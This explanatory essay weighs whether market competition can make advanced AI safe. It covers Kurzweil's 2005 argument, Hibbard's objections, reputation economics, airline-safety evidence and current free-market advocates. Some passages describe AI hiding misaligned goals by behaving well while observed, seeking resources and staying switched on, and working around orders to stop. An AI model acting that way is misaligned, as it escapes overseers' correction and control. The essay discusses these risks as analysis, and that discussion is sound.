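# Free-market optimism about AI risk and the case against it

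## What did Ray Kurzweil claim about markets and dangerous AI?

Free-market optimism about AI risk is the view that competition and customer choice will make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) acceptably safe without rules made for that purpose. Its supporters reason from ordinary goods. People stop buying what hurts them, so a firm that sells something dangerous loses money until it fixes the product or closes. Critics doubt that this works for a technology whose worst failures could harm everyone at once, including people who never bought it. An early and much more cautious version of the optimistic argument takes up one paragraph of *The Singularity Is Near*, a 2005 book by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

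In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, a public talk held by the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017, the journalist Nicholas Thompson credited Kurzweil with the first software to recognise print in any typeface and the first print-to-speech reading machine for the blind. Kurzweil later joined Google, and Observer's 2025 interview *Ray Kurzweil* lists him as a principal researcher there. He also co-founded Beyond Imagination, a company that has raised $100 million to develop humanoid robots. In 1999 he forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he has kept to that date. He expects that by 2045 people will have merged with their machines and expanded their intelligence a millionfold, which he calls the singularity.

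*Strong AI* is Kurzweil's name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work; later writers call it *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A *catastrophic risk* is a chance of harm on a global scale, up to and including human extinction. The survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sets the threshold at ten million deaths. In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit to people who are neither the buyer nor the seller, such as the neighbours of a smoky factory. A *market failure* occurs when free exchange produces a worse result for society than another feasible arrangement would.

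### The paragraph on page 420

The paragraph belongs to a chapter on the promise and peril of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, where "robotics" means strong AI. Most of the chapter concerns engineered viruses and nanobots, microscopic robots that might copy themselves out of control. Kurzweil favours a safeguard called the broadcast architecture, in which a nanobot has to fetch its replication instructions from a secure central server, whose operators can refuse to send them.

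Under the heading "Protection from 'Unfriendly' Strong AI," Kurzweil explains why this barrier would fail against strong AI. It holds only because nanobots are stupid, and an intelligent system would find a way around it. He then cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had written at length on how to design an AI that stays friendly to people even after it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky warned that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its designers have to get it right the first time.

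Kurzweil's own answer follows at once and is very short. Laid out as premises, it runs:

1. No absolute protection against strong AI exists.
2. Science and technology advance in small steps.
3. In an open free market each step has to win market acceptance, which means that people must choose to buy and use the result.
4. Strong AI is emerging from many separate efforts and will become part of civilisation's infrastructure, then of human bodies and brains. It will therefore reflect our values "because it will be us".
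5. Secretive government programmes, together with the underground development that would accompany them, would create an unstable setting in which dangerous uses would probably come out on top.

From these he concludes that an open free market offers "the most constructive environment for technology to embody widespread human values".

Kurzweil denies that any complete protection exists, so he needs to show only that a free market is better than the alternatives, not that it is safe. But in this paragraph he compares it with just one alternative, a secretive government programme. He does not mention open regulation, such as a public agency that publishes its tests. A reader could therefore accept every premise and still think that a regulated market would do better than an unregulated one.

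Kurzweil's paragraph gives two separate arguments. One is that developers abandon a bad step if customers reject it, so over many steps the technology comes closer to what people want. Kurzweil calls this argument "subtle" and leaves most of it unstated. It seems to work only if buyers can tell a good step from a bad one and the harm falls mainly on them. It also requires mistakes to be small enough to survive, which is in tension with the warning from Yudkowsky that Kurzweil has just repeated without objection.

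Kurzweil's other argument relies on people merging with machines, and it hardly depends on markets. If people absorb AI into their own brains, they bring their values with them, whether a company or a ministry built the hardware. But on his own timetable, strong AI arrives before the merger. In a Barcelona talk in March 2025, transcribed in the collection *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he predicted that AGI would arrive in 2029 and that brains would connect directly to computers in the 2030s. For some years, then, strong AI would be a separate thing that people use, and "it will be us" would be true only in the looser sense that people made it and rely on it.

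He has stood by the premise of small steps. In an October 2024 interview, also transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that AI that improves itself would bring exponential growth in capability rather than a sudden leap. He added that exponential growth keeps getting faster and can look much like a leap. That weakens the premise more than he seems to notice, because customers need time to discover a product's faults, and that time does not shrink at the same rate.

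### What the rest of the chapter recommends

In 2005, Kurzweil called the free market the best setting available, but he did not claim that it would make AI safe without intervention, and he asked for quite a lot of intervention. He wrote about the values that technology would embody, and did not suggest that good values in the wider society would guarantee safe machines.

Kurzweil puts funding for defensive technologies first. He says he urged Congress in testimony to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on them, at that time mostly on antiviral medicine, and he wants the defensive effort on strong AI to grow as strong AI gets closer. He also praises the Asilomar guidelines for gene splicing. He recounts that the biologists Maxine Singer and Paul Berg proposed that researchers stop splicing genes until they had dealt with the safety questions. After a moratorium, scientists met at Asilomar,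 California, in 1975 and agreed on rules for physical and biological containment. Kurzweil credits those rules with thirty years without a reported accident, and he thinks further targeted, temporary moratoria may occasionally be necessary.

Kurzweil calls such measures fine-grained relinquishment, meaning that researchers give up a specific dangerous capability, such as nanobots that can replicate in the wild, but continue with the rest of the field. He treats safety regulation as a form of it and says that it will remain appropriate. He sees a role for regulators and a surprisingly large one for intelligence agencies, which he expects to need occasional access even to software running inside people's bodies. He rejects broad relinquishment, the abandonment of whole fields, because he thinks it would prolong disease and poverty and ruin any country or company that tried it. He also complains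 that regulators are slow. By his account, approval of new health technologies in the United States took five to ten years, and officials gave little weight to the patients who died waiting.

The chapter's closest thing to evidence for an unregulated market is the history of computer viruses. Software companies worked with almost no regulation and minimal certification, yet defenders kept pace with attackers, and the damage was small compared with the benefits of computing. Kurzweil draws only "a small measure of comfort" from this. He grants that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, that the contest will never end and that the stakes will rise. The defenders learned by trial and error from many small attacks. Their record is a poor guide to defence against an opponent more intelligent than they are, and Kurzweil himself holds that barriers will not contain such an opponent.

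At the end of the chapter, Kurzweil lists his recommendations and then says that all of them will be inadequate against strong AI that has gone wrong. His final recommendation, which does not mention markets, is to foster liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity in society at large, in the hope that machines developed in that society will share these values. He writes, "If this sounds vague, it is," and calls the strategy "certainly not foolproof".

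This helps to explain why Sotala and Yampolskiy file Kurzweil under "Foster positive values". They sort the proposals for dealing with AGI into action by society, external constraints on the machines, and internal design. An argument about markets would fit naturally under legal and economic controls, one of their headings for action by society, but they use that heading for writers such as the economist Robin Hanson, who wants a legal order in which AGIs respect human property and get what they want by trade. They say Kurzweil generally supports regulation and partial relinquishment but fears that neither will be enough for AGI, and they leave market acceptance out of their summary. That reading is defensible, since Kurzweil names his primary strategy in his final recommendation. On this reading, the paragraph on page 420 describes the conditions under which the machines are most likely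 to acquire society's values.

Sotala and Yampolskiy then object to all proposals that rely on integrating AGI into society. They argue that some AGIs might never adopt cooperative values in any society, and that an AGI with the wrong goals could hide them by behaving well throughout its upbringing. Somebody would have to keep such systems in check, and as AGIs grew powerful, only other AGIs that were reliably safe could do it. A society would therefore need to know how to build a safe AGI before it could depend on integration. They add that integration can only work if AGI gains power slowly. Concealment is at least as much a problem for market acceptance as for good upbringing, because customers see only how a product behaves. Sotala and Yampolskiy are more favorable to the other half of Kurzweil's case, and they list merging with machines, along with regulation, among the more promising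 proposals for the medium term.

Kurzweil has also been misread as more confident than he was. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on the existential dangers of AI, presents him as optimistic about humanity's ability to control human-level AI, in contrast to Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay raised the possibility of human extinction. But in his 2005 chapter, Kurzweil wrote nearly the opposite, that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". He was optimistic about what an uncontrolled AI would turn out to value.

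### Hibbard's objections

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, reviewed Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near* in October 2005, within weeks of its publication. He mostly liked the book but thought it failed on the subject of dangerous AI. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) pointed out that Kurzweil describes dangerous scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots in detail but offers nothing comparable for AI. He then criticized Kurzweil's claim that AI will reflect our values because it will be us.

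"But which of us?" Hibbard asked. He answered that it would be the wealthy and powerful, and everyone else later if the wealthy allowed it. Without regulation, he expected AI to extend existing military and economic competition until the gaps in intelligence between humans were larger than the present gap between humans and their pets. People would still have their competitive instincts. Hibbard wanted the public to hear about this prospect and decide whether they wanted it.

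Kurzweil's text offers a partial answer. He speaks of *widespread* human values and many diverse efforts, and he then predicts a general shift from centralised technologies to distributed ones. If that shift happens, no small group will own the result. But this is a forecast, and Hibbard worries that unregulated competition would make it false. The word "acceptance" doesn't help much either, because buyers with more money have more say over what firms build.

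Hibbard's second argument compared AI with nuclear weapons. "We" build and control those too, so by Kurzweil's logic they reflect our values and need no regulation. Surely, Hibbard argued, Kurzweil did not think an open market in warheads would have been better than the secretive government programmes that controlled them. Kurzweil could reply, though he does not, that his argument about market acceptance does not apply to nuclear weapons, because they never passed through a long series of steps that ordinary customers could refuse. This reply does not support his argument that AI is "us", because nuclear arsenals also express, in some sense, the values of the societies that built them, and that has never been a reason to worry less about them.

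Hibbard's third objection drew on an opinion article that Kurzweil himself had co-written. On 17 October 2005, Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a computer scientist known for his alarm about new technologies, argued in the *New York Times* against making public the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard took this as proof that Kurzweil preferred secretive government programmes for viruses, and Hibbard thought AI was more dangerous than viruses. He overstates the case a little, since withholding one document is very different from running a secret development programme and is the kind of narrow restriction that fine-grained relinquishment allows. Still, the article does not fit easily with the chapter, where Kurzweil argues that attempts to restrict knowledge of software viruses would have made computing less stable. If secrecy sometimes protects people, Kurzweil needs to explain when it does and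 why it would not do so with strong AI.

Kurzweil is most open to objection on his claim that no purely technical strategy can work, because a greater intelligence will always get around measures devised by a lesser one. Hibbard replied that this is true of barriers but not of motives, since engineers might design an AI that does not *want* to get around its safeguards. Other people would build machines that broke the rules, so he proposed compliant AIs that could help detect and eliminate them. He noted that Kurzweil recommends the same sort of investment in defence against rogue viruses and nanobots. Kurzweil's book does mention Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI, and he calls such proposals useful for discussion but doubts that they can absolutely ensure good behaviour. That doubt is fair, but a method can be very valuable without an absolute guarantee, and Kurzweil does not offer one for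 markets either.

Hibbard complained that Kurzweil discusses only whether regulation would slow progress and never whether AI should be regulated. This is nearly right, because although the chapter endorses safety regulation in general terms, its examples come from biology and nanotechnology.

### What Kurzweil has said since

In his later statements, Kurzweil put more emphasis on public institutions and less on markets. In 2014 he wrote *Don’t Fear Artificial Intelligence* for TIME, replying to the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who had warned that AI might threaten civilisation. There he gave his clearest answer to Hibbard's question about who "us" is, saying that AI is in "1 billion or 2 billion hands" rather than one or two. That describes who uses AI through a smartphone, but he did not address who decides what the systems are like. For safety he pointed again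 to Asilomar, suggested giving each AI program a clearly defined mission and encrypted safeguards against unauthorised use, and named work on "our human governance and social institutions" as the most important approach.

At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2017, Thompson asked Kurzweil what lawmakers should do. Kurzweil dismissed both banning the technology and slowing it down, but noted that many of the ethical guidelines for biotechnology had since become law, which he called the goal. Thompson offered options such as compulsory data sharing to keep markets competitive or a government-run AI project. Kurzweil chose open-source data and algorithms, which he thought would combine with falling prices to spread the benefits. According to the Council's record of the conversation, he also said that he worried about existential risks even as an optimist.

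In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter on AI. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the letter asked developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading system, for six months, and did not cover other research or existing products. Kurzweil did not sign it, although it was close in form to the targeted, temporary moratorium he had allowed for in 2005. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (2023), he objected that the criterion was "too vague to be practical" and that a pause would hold back work on medicine, education and renewable energy. He thought a more tailored approach could meet the signers' concerns, but did not say what it would be.

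Kurzweil also argued against a pause on the grounds that those who agreed to it might fall far behind corporations or nations that did not. This is a sound objection to a voluntary pause, but in making it he effectively admits that competition can put careful developers at a disadvantage. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the free market is the best environment for good values to take hold.

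Kurzweil returned to the market argument in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. *The Promise and Peril of AI* (Kurzweil, 2024), an essay he adapted from the book, introduces it as "one hopeful argument", whereas in 2005 he had written "I believe". He now argues that developers have strong incentives to optimise AGI for beneficial purposes because people will create it to solve real human problems. He still claims that AI will in an important sense *be* us, but he drops the contrast with secretive government programmes. He welcomes the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries pledged in 2023 to prioritise safe AI development, and the European Union's AI Act, which regulates high-risk systems. He says that early rules will contain mistakes and that the question is how fast policymakers learn.

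Kurzweil worries more about competition than the phrase "free market" would suggest. He praises the principles that came out of the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI because they encourage "noncompetitive dynamics" in development. He still expects military powers to race for superintelligent AI, and he warns that they could neglect the precautions that keep AI aligned with human interests. He does not ask whether companies might do the same. He still calls better governance and social institutions the most important approach, but he also urges a focus on making AI systems safe and aligned, and he sees promise in some research on getting a model to report everything relevant it knows instead of what its users would like to hear. That brings him closer to Hibbard's position than he was in 2005. So does his example of humanity handling a dangerous technology well, which is the restraint by governments,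 not customers, that has so far prevented nuclear war.

Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would spread across many hands, and in 2014 he stated this as fact, but by the end of the essay he calls it something to "work toward". Reviewers of the 2024 book wanted more of this caution. In its review, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Publishers Weekly wrote that Kurzweil treated the possible harms of advanced technology "largely in passing", and Sarosiek, in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, faulted him for neglecting ethical, social and existential dilemmas. The essay shows that he did not ignore the dangers, so the reviewers' complaint is about how much attention he gave them.

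At a talk in Barcelona in 2025, Kurzweil said that the risks of AI were real, that people were taking them seriously, and that he was "not totally optimistic", because superpowers might use AI to control people. The moderator then asked whether humans would keep control of AI systems. Kurzweil answered that online information was becoming more positive and that earlier concerns had been overcome. According to *Ray Kurzweil*, his main example that day was hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, which he said was becoming much less frequent. Users notice hallucinations and complain about them, so companies have a strong commercial reason to fix them. But hallucination has little bearing on whether a capable system might pursue its own aims.

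Six months later, Observer asked what kept him up at night, and he said it was excitement, not fear. Without mentioning markets, he explained that AI is "evolving from within us" and will reflect our values, knowledge and beliefs.

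## How can a market make a product safer without a regulator?

Kurzweil did not say how market acceptance would eliminate dangerous steps. Economists have explained how this happens with ordinary goods, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

The first incentive to make a product safer is repeat business. A company that sells access to a language model, the kind of AI that answers questions and carries out tasks in text, earns its money from subscriptions and usage fees. A customer who has a bad experience can stop paying next month, and the company then loses every later sale to that customer, as well as sales to anyone the customer warns. A shared brand can make the loss larger. If a company sells a chatbot, a coding tool and a search service under the same name, a scandal about the chatbot can drive customers away from all three.

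Many buyers of AI models are businesses, which can judge a model better than ordinary users may be able to. A bank that wants to offer a model to its customers can hire people to test it, compare suppliers and write its demands into a contract. It has reason to do this because customers will blame the bank if something goes wrong. Its caution protects thousands of people who know nothing about AI. Rose (1991) makes a similar point about aircraft in *Fear of Flying*, a review of economic research on airline safety. Manufacturers sell planes to airlines, which understand how they work very well, even though passengers may not.

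Another mechanism is more specific to AI, where much of the work that makes a model safe also makes it useful. A coding assistant that deletes files its user told it to keep is slightly misaligned and also a bad product. Training a model to follow instructions and admit ignorance improves the product. Hallucination, Kurzweil's own example, fits this pattern well. If safety and usefulness overlap enough, the optimist's argument hardly requires customers to care about safety, though how much they overlap depends on what buyers actually reward.

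### Klein and Leffler's model of reputation

A firm could still take its customers' money and cut corners. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) explains why it might not, using a model that deliberately leaves out courts to enforce contracts and assumes managers care only about wealth. Buyers cannot judge quality beyond some minimum before they buy. But they know who made the product and tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them from the next period on. Leaving out courts makes some sense because quality that is hard to measure is also hard to prove to a judge. The paper's example is the taste of a hamburger, and much of what people want from a chatbot would be equally hard to prove.

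Klein and Leffler show that firms may still cheat even when buyers share everything they learn about them. Under textbook competition, the price falls until it only just covers the cost of making a good product. An honest firm then earns nothing above its costs, so it loses nothing by giving up future sales. It makes more money by selling a cheap version once at the full price and leaving. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than minimum quality, so the good product disappears from the market.

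The remedy is a price above cost. If customers pay this premium, a firm will keep its promise as long as the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more today than the one-off gain. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money". They trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers had to trust them with precious metal.

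Suppose an honest firm earns a margin of 2 a year and could make a one-time saving of 5 by skipping its safety tests. A constant yearly sum that goes on forever is worth that sum divided by the discount rate, the rate at which the firm marks down future money. At 10%, the margin is worth 2 / 0.10 = 20, so the firm runs the tests. At 50%, it is worth 2 / 0.50 = 4, so the firm skips them. The decision changes at 40%, where the margin is worth 5, the same as the saving.

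Few firms borrow at anything like 50%, but a firm that expects to lose its market may discount the future just as steeply. Suppose the same firm has a discount rate of 10% but also faces a yearly chance that a rival permanently overtakes it and its margin drops to zero. Once that chance passes about 21%, its future margins are worth less than 5, and at about 27% the firm is in the same position as one with a discount rate of 50%. A short horizon has a similar effect. Three years of the margin are worth 4.97 at 10%, so a manager who expects to leave after three years, with no stake in what comes later, would narrowly prefer to cheat.

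Klein and Leffler also show that no price premium is high enough to prevent cheating if everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale. The firm will cheat in the final period because it has no later sales to protect. Buyers know this and pay only for minimum quality in that period. The firm then has no future premium to protect in the period before, so it will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Reputation can still sustain quality if the end date is uncertain.

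The model also assumes that buyers always find out about skipped tests. If they find out only some of the time, the firm's expected loss is 20 multiplied by the chance that they do. If that chance is below one in four, cheating is profitable even at a discount rate of 10%.

A premium would normally attract new firms until competition wiped it out. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms compete away the profit by spending on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as signs, shop fittings and advertising. This spending works as collateral, so buyers have a reason to trust an expensively advertised brand even if the advertisements contain no information. As evidence that people pay for this kind of assurance, they note that generic brands had 7% of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin. Production equipment can also serve as collateral if the firm could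 not resell it for what it paid. On this reasoning, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) has a lot to lose, since it could hardly recover its training costs if its customers left.

This model also gives optimists some reason to worry, because firms in it stay honest to protect high margins or sunk investments, and a price war reduces those margins. Klein and Leffler add that reputation works badly where a cheating firm can expand its output enormously at little cost. Their extreme case is money, which costs almost nothing to print and which governments usually supply. Access to an AI model is a less extreme case, because a developer can copy the software for almost nothing but needs computing power to run it. Klein and Leffler also allow that government standards may cost less than reputation where cheating is very profitable and contracts are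 expensive to write and enforce.

### Evidence from airlines

Airlines are a good test of whether reputation makes a product safer. Passengers cannot inspect an engine, but crashes are public. Economists can also compare safety before and after 1978, when the United States stopped controlling fares and routes.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit*, examined 56 fatal airline accidents between 1964 and 1987. They used the fall in the airline's share price after each crash to estimate how much future profit investors thought it had lost. According to Rose's review, they classified 34 of the accidents as involving pilot error and 22 as not the carrier's fault. After the pilot-error crashes, shares fell by about 1.6% in one day and 2.3% in two, an average loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars.

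Airlines insure their aircraft and their liability to passengers almost completely, so most of this loss must reflect later problems that investors expected. Mitchell and Maloney traced part of it to higher insurance premiums. In the five years after a crash that was its fault, an airline paid extra liability premiums totaling about 90% of its annual premium before the crash. Together with higher premiums for insuring its aircraft, these increases were worth about $10 million, or a third to a half of the fall in share value. The rest probably reflects an expected loss of customers.

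They concluded that investors don't penalize airlines for accidents they did not cause. Rose is more cautious. Share prices fell about half as much for airlines that were not at fault as for those that were, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a statistically significant difference.

In a 1988 study that Rose also reviews, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman directly examined whether airlines lose customers after a crash. Across 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board, the airline's share price fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day. They found virtually no effect on demand before deregulation, but for 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, they estimated that the airline lost 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, spread over four months. That would be a serious penalty of more than $100 million in revenue per crash, but the sample is small and the result is borderline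 statistically significant at best. The revenue loss is also much larger than the fall in share value, and Rose doubts that savings from carrying fewer passengers could explain the gap.

The evidence on aircraft makers is more mixed. After an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979 and killed 273 people, its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days. It lost another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration, the American safety regulator, grounded every DC-10. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, the company's share price hardly moved, even though early reports blamed the design of the hydraulic system. About one in three travellers who would otherwise have booked a DC-10 avoided it in the first two weeks, but within eight weeks bookings were back to within 10% of their earlier level. Rose therefore thinks it is premature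 to credit reputation, because investors in 1979 may have been reacting mainly to the regulator.

Later research has not settled the matter. Krieger and Chen (2015), in *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault*, found that a typical accident leaves the manufacturer's share price nearly 0.5% lower than would otherwise be expected, and that the reaction differs strikingly depending on who might be at fault. This supports Mitchell and Maloney's idea that investors distinguish between causes, although the average penalty is small. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, accept that airline shares move a lot after accidents but deny that this gives airlines a direct motive to be safer. They attribute the movements to investors who hold airline shares for the short term.

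Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025) reported that the airline's shares did not fall sharply after one of its jets crashed in early 2025. One case proves little, because investors may have thought the airline was not at fault. But the article also puts payments to victims' families at $2.4 million to $4.1 million per passenger, or at least $240 million for a hundred deaths. Much of the financial pressure on an airline therefore comes from liability law, through its insurers, and a market without such law would not create that pressure.

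Another of Rose's studies bears on Klein and Leffler's claim that a firm needs a profit margin to stay honest. She followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents the following year. A rise of five percentage points in operating margin was associated with about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal ones. The link was clearest among small and mid-size airlines and may not hold for the largest. Reputation is only one possible explanation, since a struggling airline may lack the cash for maintenance.

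Airline deregulation gives the optimist some encouragement. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, reports that major domestic airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year from 1955 to 1977 and 21.6 a year from 1978 to 1990, although people flew far more. Price competition evidently did not wreck safety, though critics had predicted it would. Rose finds that accident rates continued the downward trend of earlier decades, so there is no sign that competition improved them either. McKenzie also points out that the government stopped setting fares and routes, but the FAA went on enforcing its safety standards.

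Commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes, show the effects of both reputation and regulation. As a group they had much worse safety records than the jet airlines, but those in the network of Allegheny, a larger carrier that became USAir, matched the jets' record over the 1970s. An optimist could reasonably credit Allegheny with policing its partners to protect its brand. But in the late 1970s the FAA also tightened its rules on pilots, training and maintenance for commuter airlines in general, and their passenger fatality rate fell by more than half, so reputation alone had evidently left them much less safe than they could be.

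### A model of the AI supply chain

Airlines deal with their passengers directly, while AI often reaches the public through another business. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build it into their products. Its running example is travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the reputational damage or fines. The provider loses nothing directly, because it does not fully control how the agencies train and use the model.

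The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, which benefits every agency.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do with its own data, which benefits only that agency.
4. The agencies compete for travellers by choosing how much to sell.

Everyone maximises profit and looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game from the last step backwards. An agency's cost per unit sold is *a* + *b* / *N*^β, where *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model and *b* scales the extra cost of imperfect training. *N* is the total safety data, consisting of the agency's own data and a discounted contribution from the provider, and β measures how easily the model learns from it. More data reduces accidents, but each extra batch helps less than the one before.

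Accidents cost the agencies money, so the agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model. The provider then profits from safety even though accidents never cost it anything directly. This formalizes the argument about business customers. If the provider does more safety training, the agencies do less of their own, but the total amount of safety training never falls.

Tsoy then shows that the agencies spend more than would maximise the profit of the whole industry, provider included. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it win sales from its rivals. Those sales add to the agency's profit but not to the industry's, because the traveller has only moved from one agency to another. In Tsoy's formulas, with five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), a given cost reduction is worth about 2.3 times as much to the agency that makes it as to the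 industry.

More competition does not always bring more safety. Extra rivals shrink each agency's sales and profits, so an agency gains less from making its chatbot safer, and total spending on safety can fall. Thin margins pose a similar problem in Klein and Leffler's model.

The provider has a weaker incentive because it pays the full cost of safety training that helps all the agencies, but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. When the agencies also do some training themselves, the provider spends less than would be best for the industry. The agencies would gladly pay it to do more, but they negotiate their fees separately, so this doesn't happen. If the provider does all the training, it can spend either more or less than would be best. It spends more when it has more customers, has a stronger bargaining position, or charges a flat subscription instead of a fee for each unit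 of text. The shortfall is awkward for optimists because the provider builds the underlying model.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and studies only "lower-impact errors" that become steadily rarer with more training data. The model contains no data on real firms. Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes the product less useful, so the model is not evidence that safety and usefulness overlap. Tsoy also assumes that AI gives no agency enough of an advantage to drive the others out of business. In an extension with several providers, Tsoy argues that competition would lower their fees without changing what they spend on safety, if switching is costly for customers. But that version leaves out any race between developers, because no provider gains by releasing a model first.

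### What the mechanisms have in common

Klein and Leffler's firms, the airlines and Tsoy's travel agencies all face pressure to be safe under the same conditions:

- The harm falls on customers, or on people whose complaints customers will act on. An airline's victims are mostly its own passengers. Someone harmed by an AI system they never bought has no subscription to cancel.
- Customers notice the harm. A plane crash is news within hours, but a model that behaves well whenever people are checking gives them nothing to react to.
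- Customers can trace the harm to its source. If they cannot tell whose product failed, Klein and Leffler point out, the whole industry loses sales and the guilty firm bears only part of the cost. Even a plane crash can mislead people at first. McDonnell Douglas shares recovered some of their losses in 1979, after new information pointed to bad maintenance.
- The firm survives the accident and still has business to lose. The threat of lost sales can never exceed what those sales are worth. In the worked example that is 20, whether the accident does damage of 30 or 30,000. A firm close to bankruptcy has less at stake than that, and an accident that destroyed the market itself would leave no customers to take their business elsewhere.

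## Who argues today for leaving AI safety to the market?

Few of the people who now want governments to leave AI alone claim that harm from advanced systems would meet these conditions. The plainest statement of the market argument comes from an opponent, the British futurist David Wood. In Transpolitica's *No easy solutions*, he imagines two robot makers, one whose robots occasionally hurt people and one whose robots never do. Buyers prefer the safe robots and the careless company goes bankrupt, so nobody stays in business long enough to build a robot that threatens humanity. Some of the best-known defenders of a free market in AI instead say that machines will never threaten humanity. Others accept that they might but expect governments to make things worse.

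### Andreessen and the accelerationists

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In June 2023 he published a 7,000-word essay, Andreessen (2023), *Why AI Will Save the World*, which is the most widely read case against regulating AI. His firm promoted the essay with a recorded conversation, Andreessen and Casado (2023), *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, which the firm billed as explaining why the free market should decide the future of AI.

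Andreessen considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last and calls the first a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It is not alive and did not evolve to fight for survival, so it cannot want to kill anyone, any more than a toaster can. He adds that people who hold this fear cannot say what evidence would prove them wrong.

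Andreessen never explains how a market would make a dangerous AI safe, because he thinks there is no such AI to worry about. In his essay, he credits competition with lowering prices, giving everyone access to AI and keeping large companies from becoming complacent.

The danger does not depend on AI being alive, however. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a powerful system could be disastrous if it were merely indifferent to people. Extra resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable system would have reason to seek both, whatever its designers had asked for. It would not need feelings to do this, just as a chess program needs none to capture a queen. Andreessen's demand for a testable claim is more reasonable, but calling the idea a category error rejects it before any test has been run. Researchers can test whether a system with a goal works around an order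 to stop, and if they repeatedly fail to find such behaviour, that should reassure people.

The writer Alan Jacobs, who published Andreessen's essay with his own notes, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone either. But he thinks Andreessen failed to answer the question and mostly insulted his opponents, for example by calling them members of a cult. Jacobs also notices that Andreessen calls AI "infinitely compassionate" when describing its benefits but treats it as only code when describing its risks.

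To address the fear he accepts, Andreessen wants the police to enforce existing laws and governments to work with companies on defensive uses of AI. He considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk, and he wants the government to help prevent it. Two of the five points in his plan therefore give the state a large role, though he wants AI development to stay free from government restrictions.

He went further in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). In it he endorses accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. His reading list begins with two founders of effective accelerationism, @BasedBeffJezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and @bayeslord. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology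 and markets to advance as fast as possible.

Andreessen insists that this process serves people. The founding e/acc posts of 2022 are less reassuring, because they express no particular loyalty to biological forms of intelligence. If someone could accept machines replacing humanity, their view of progress is not an argument that markets will keep people safe.

### Thierer and the US administration

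Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, takes the risks more seriously. His main idea is permissionless innovation. *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer, 2023) says the law should treat a new AI product as innocent until proven guilty. It contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must show that a product is safe before releasing it.

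Thierer does not propose a market without law. He lists the safeguards he would keep:

- voluntary standards and codes of conduct, which he calls soft law
- consumer protection agencies, and regulators with the power to recall products
- courts, which can award damages for harm
- reputation and competition, because firms fear bad press and lost customers

Klein and Leffler modelled the mechanism in the last item, which Thierer covers in one short paragraph. Recalls and lawsuits generally begin after a product has shown a defect or hurt someone, so his system depends on people surviving the first failure and learning from it.

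Thierer applies the same approach to the largest dangers. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he asks whether global controls would work and whether they might create even bigger risks. He calls bans and pauses futile, since many countries would never give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing, and he thinks a worldwide regulator would be unworkable and unwise. He prefers constant communication between governments, developers and professional bodies. He allows that precaution may be right for particular uses, such as pervasive facial recognition by police. Elsewhere he writes that restraints are easiest to justify when the harm is probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he concedes that a genuine existential threat would call for binding law. Much of his disagreement with the critics is about whether advanced AI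 is such a threat.

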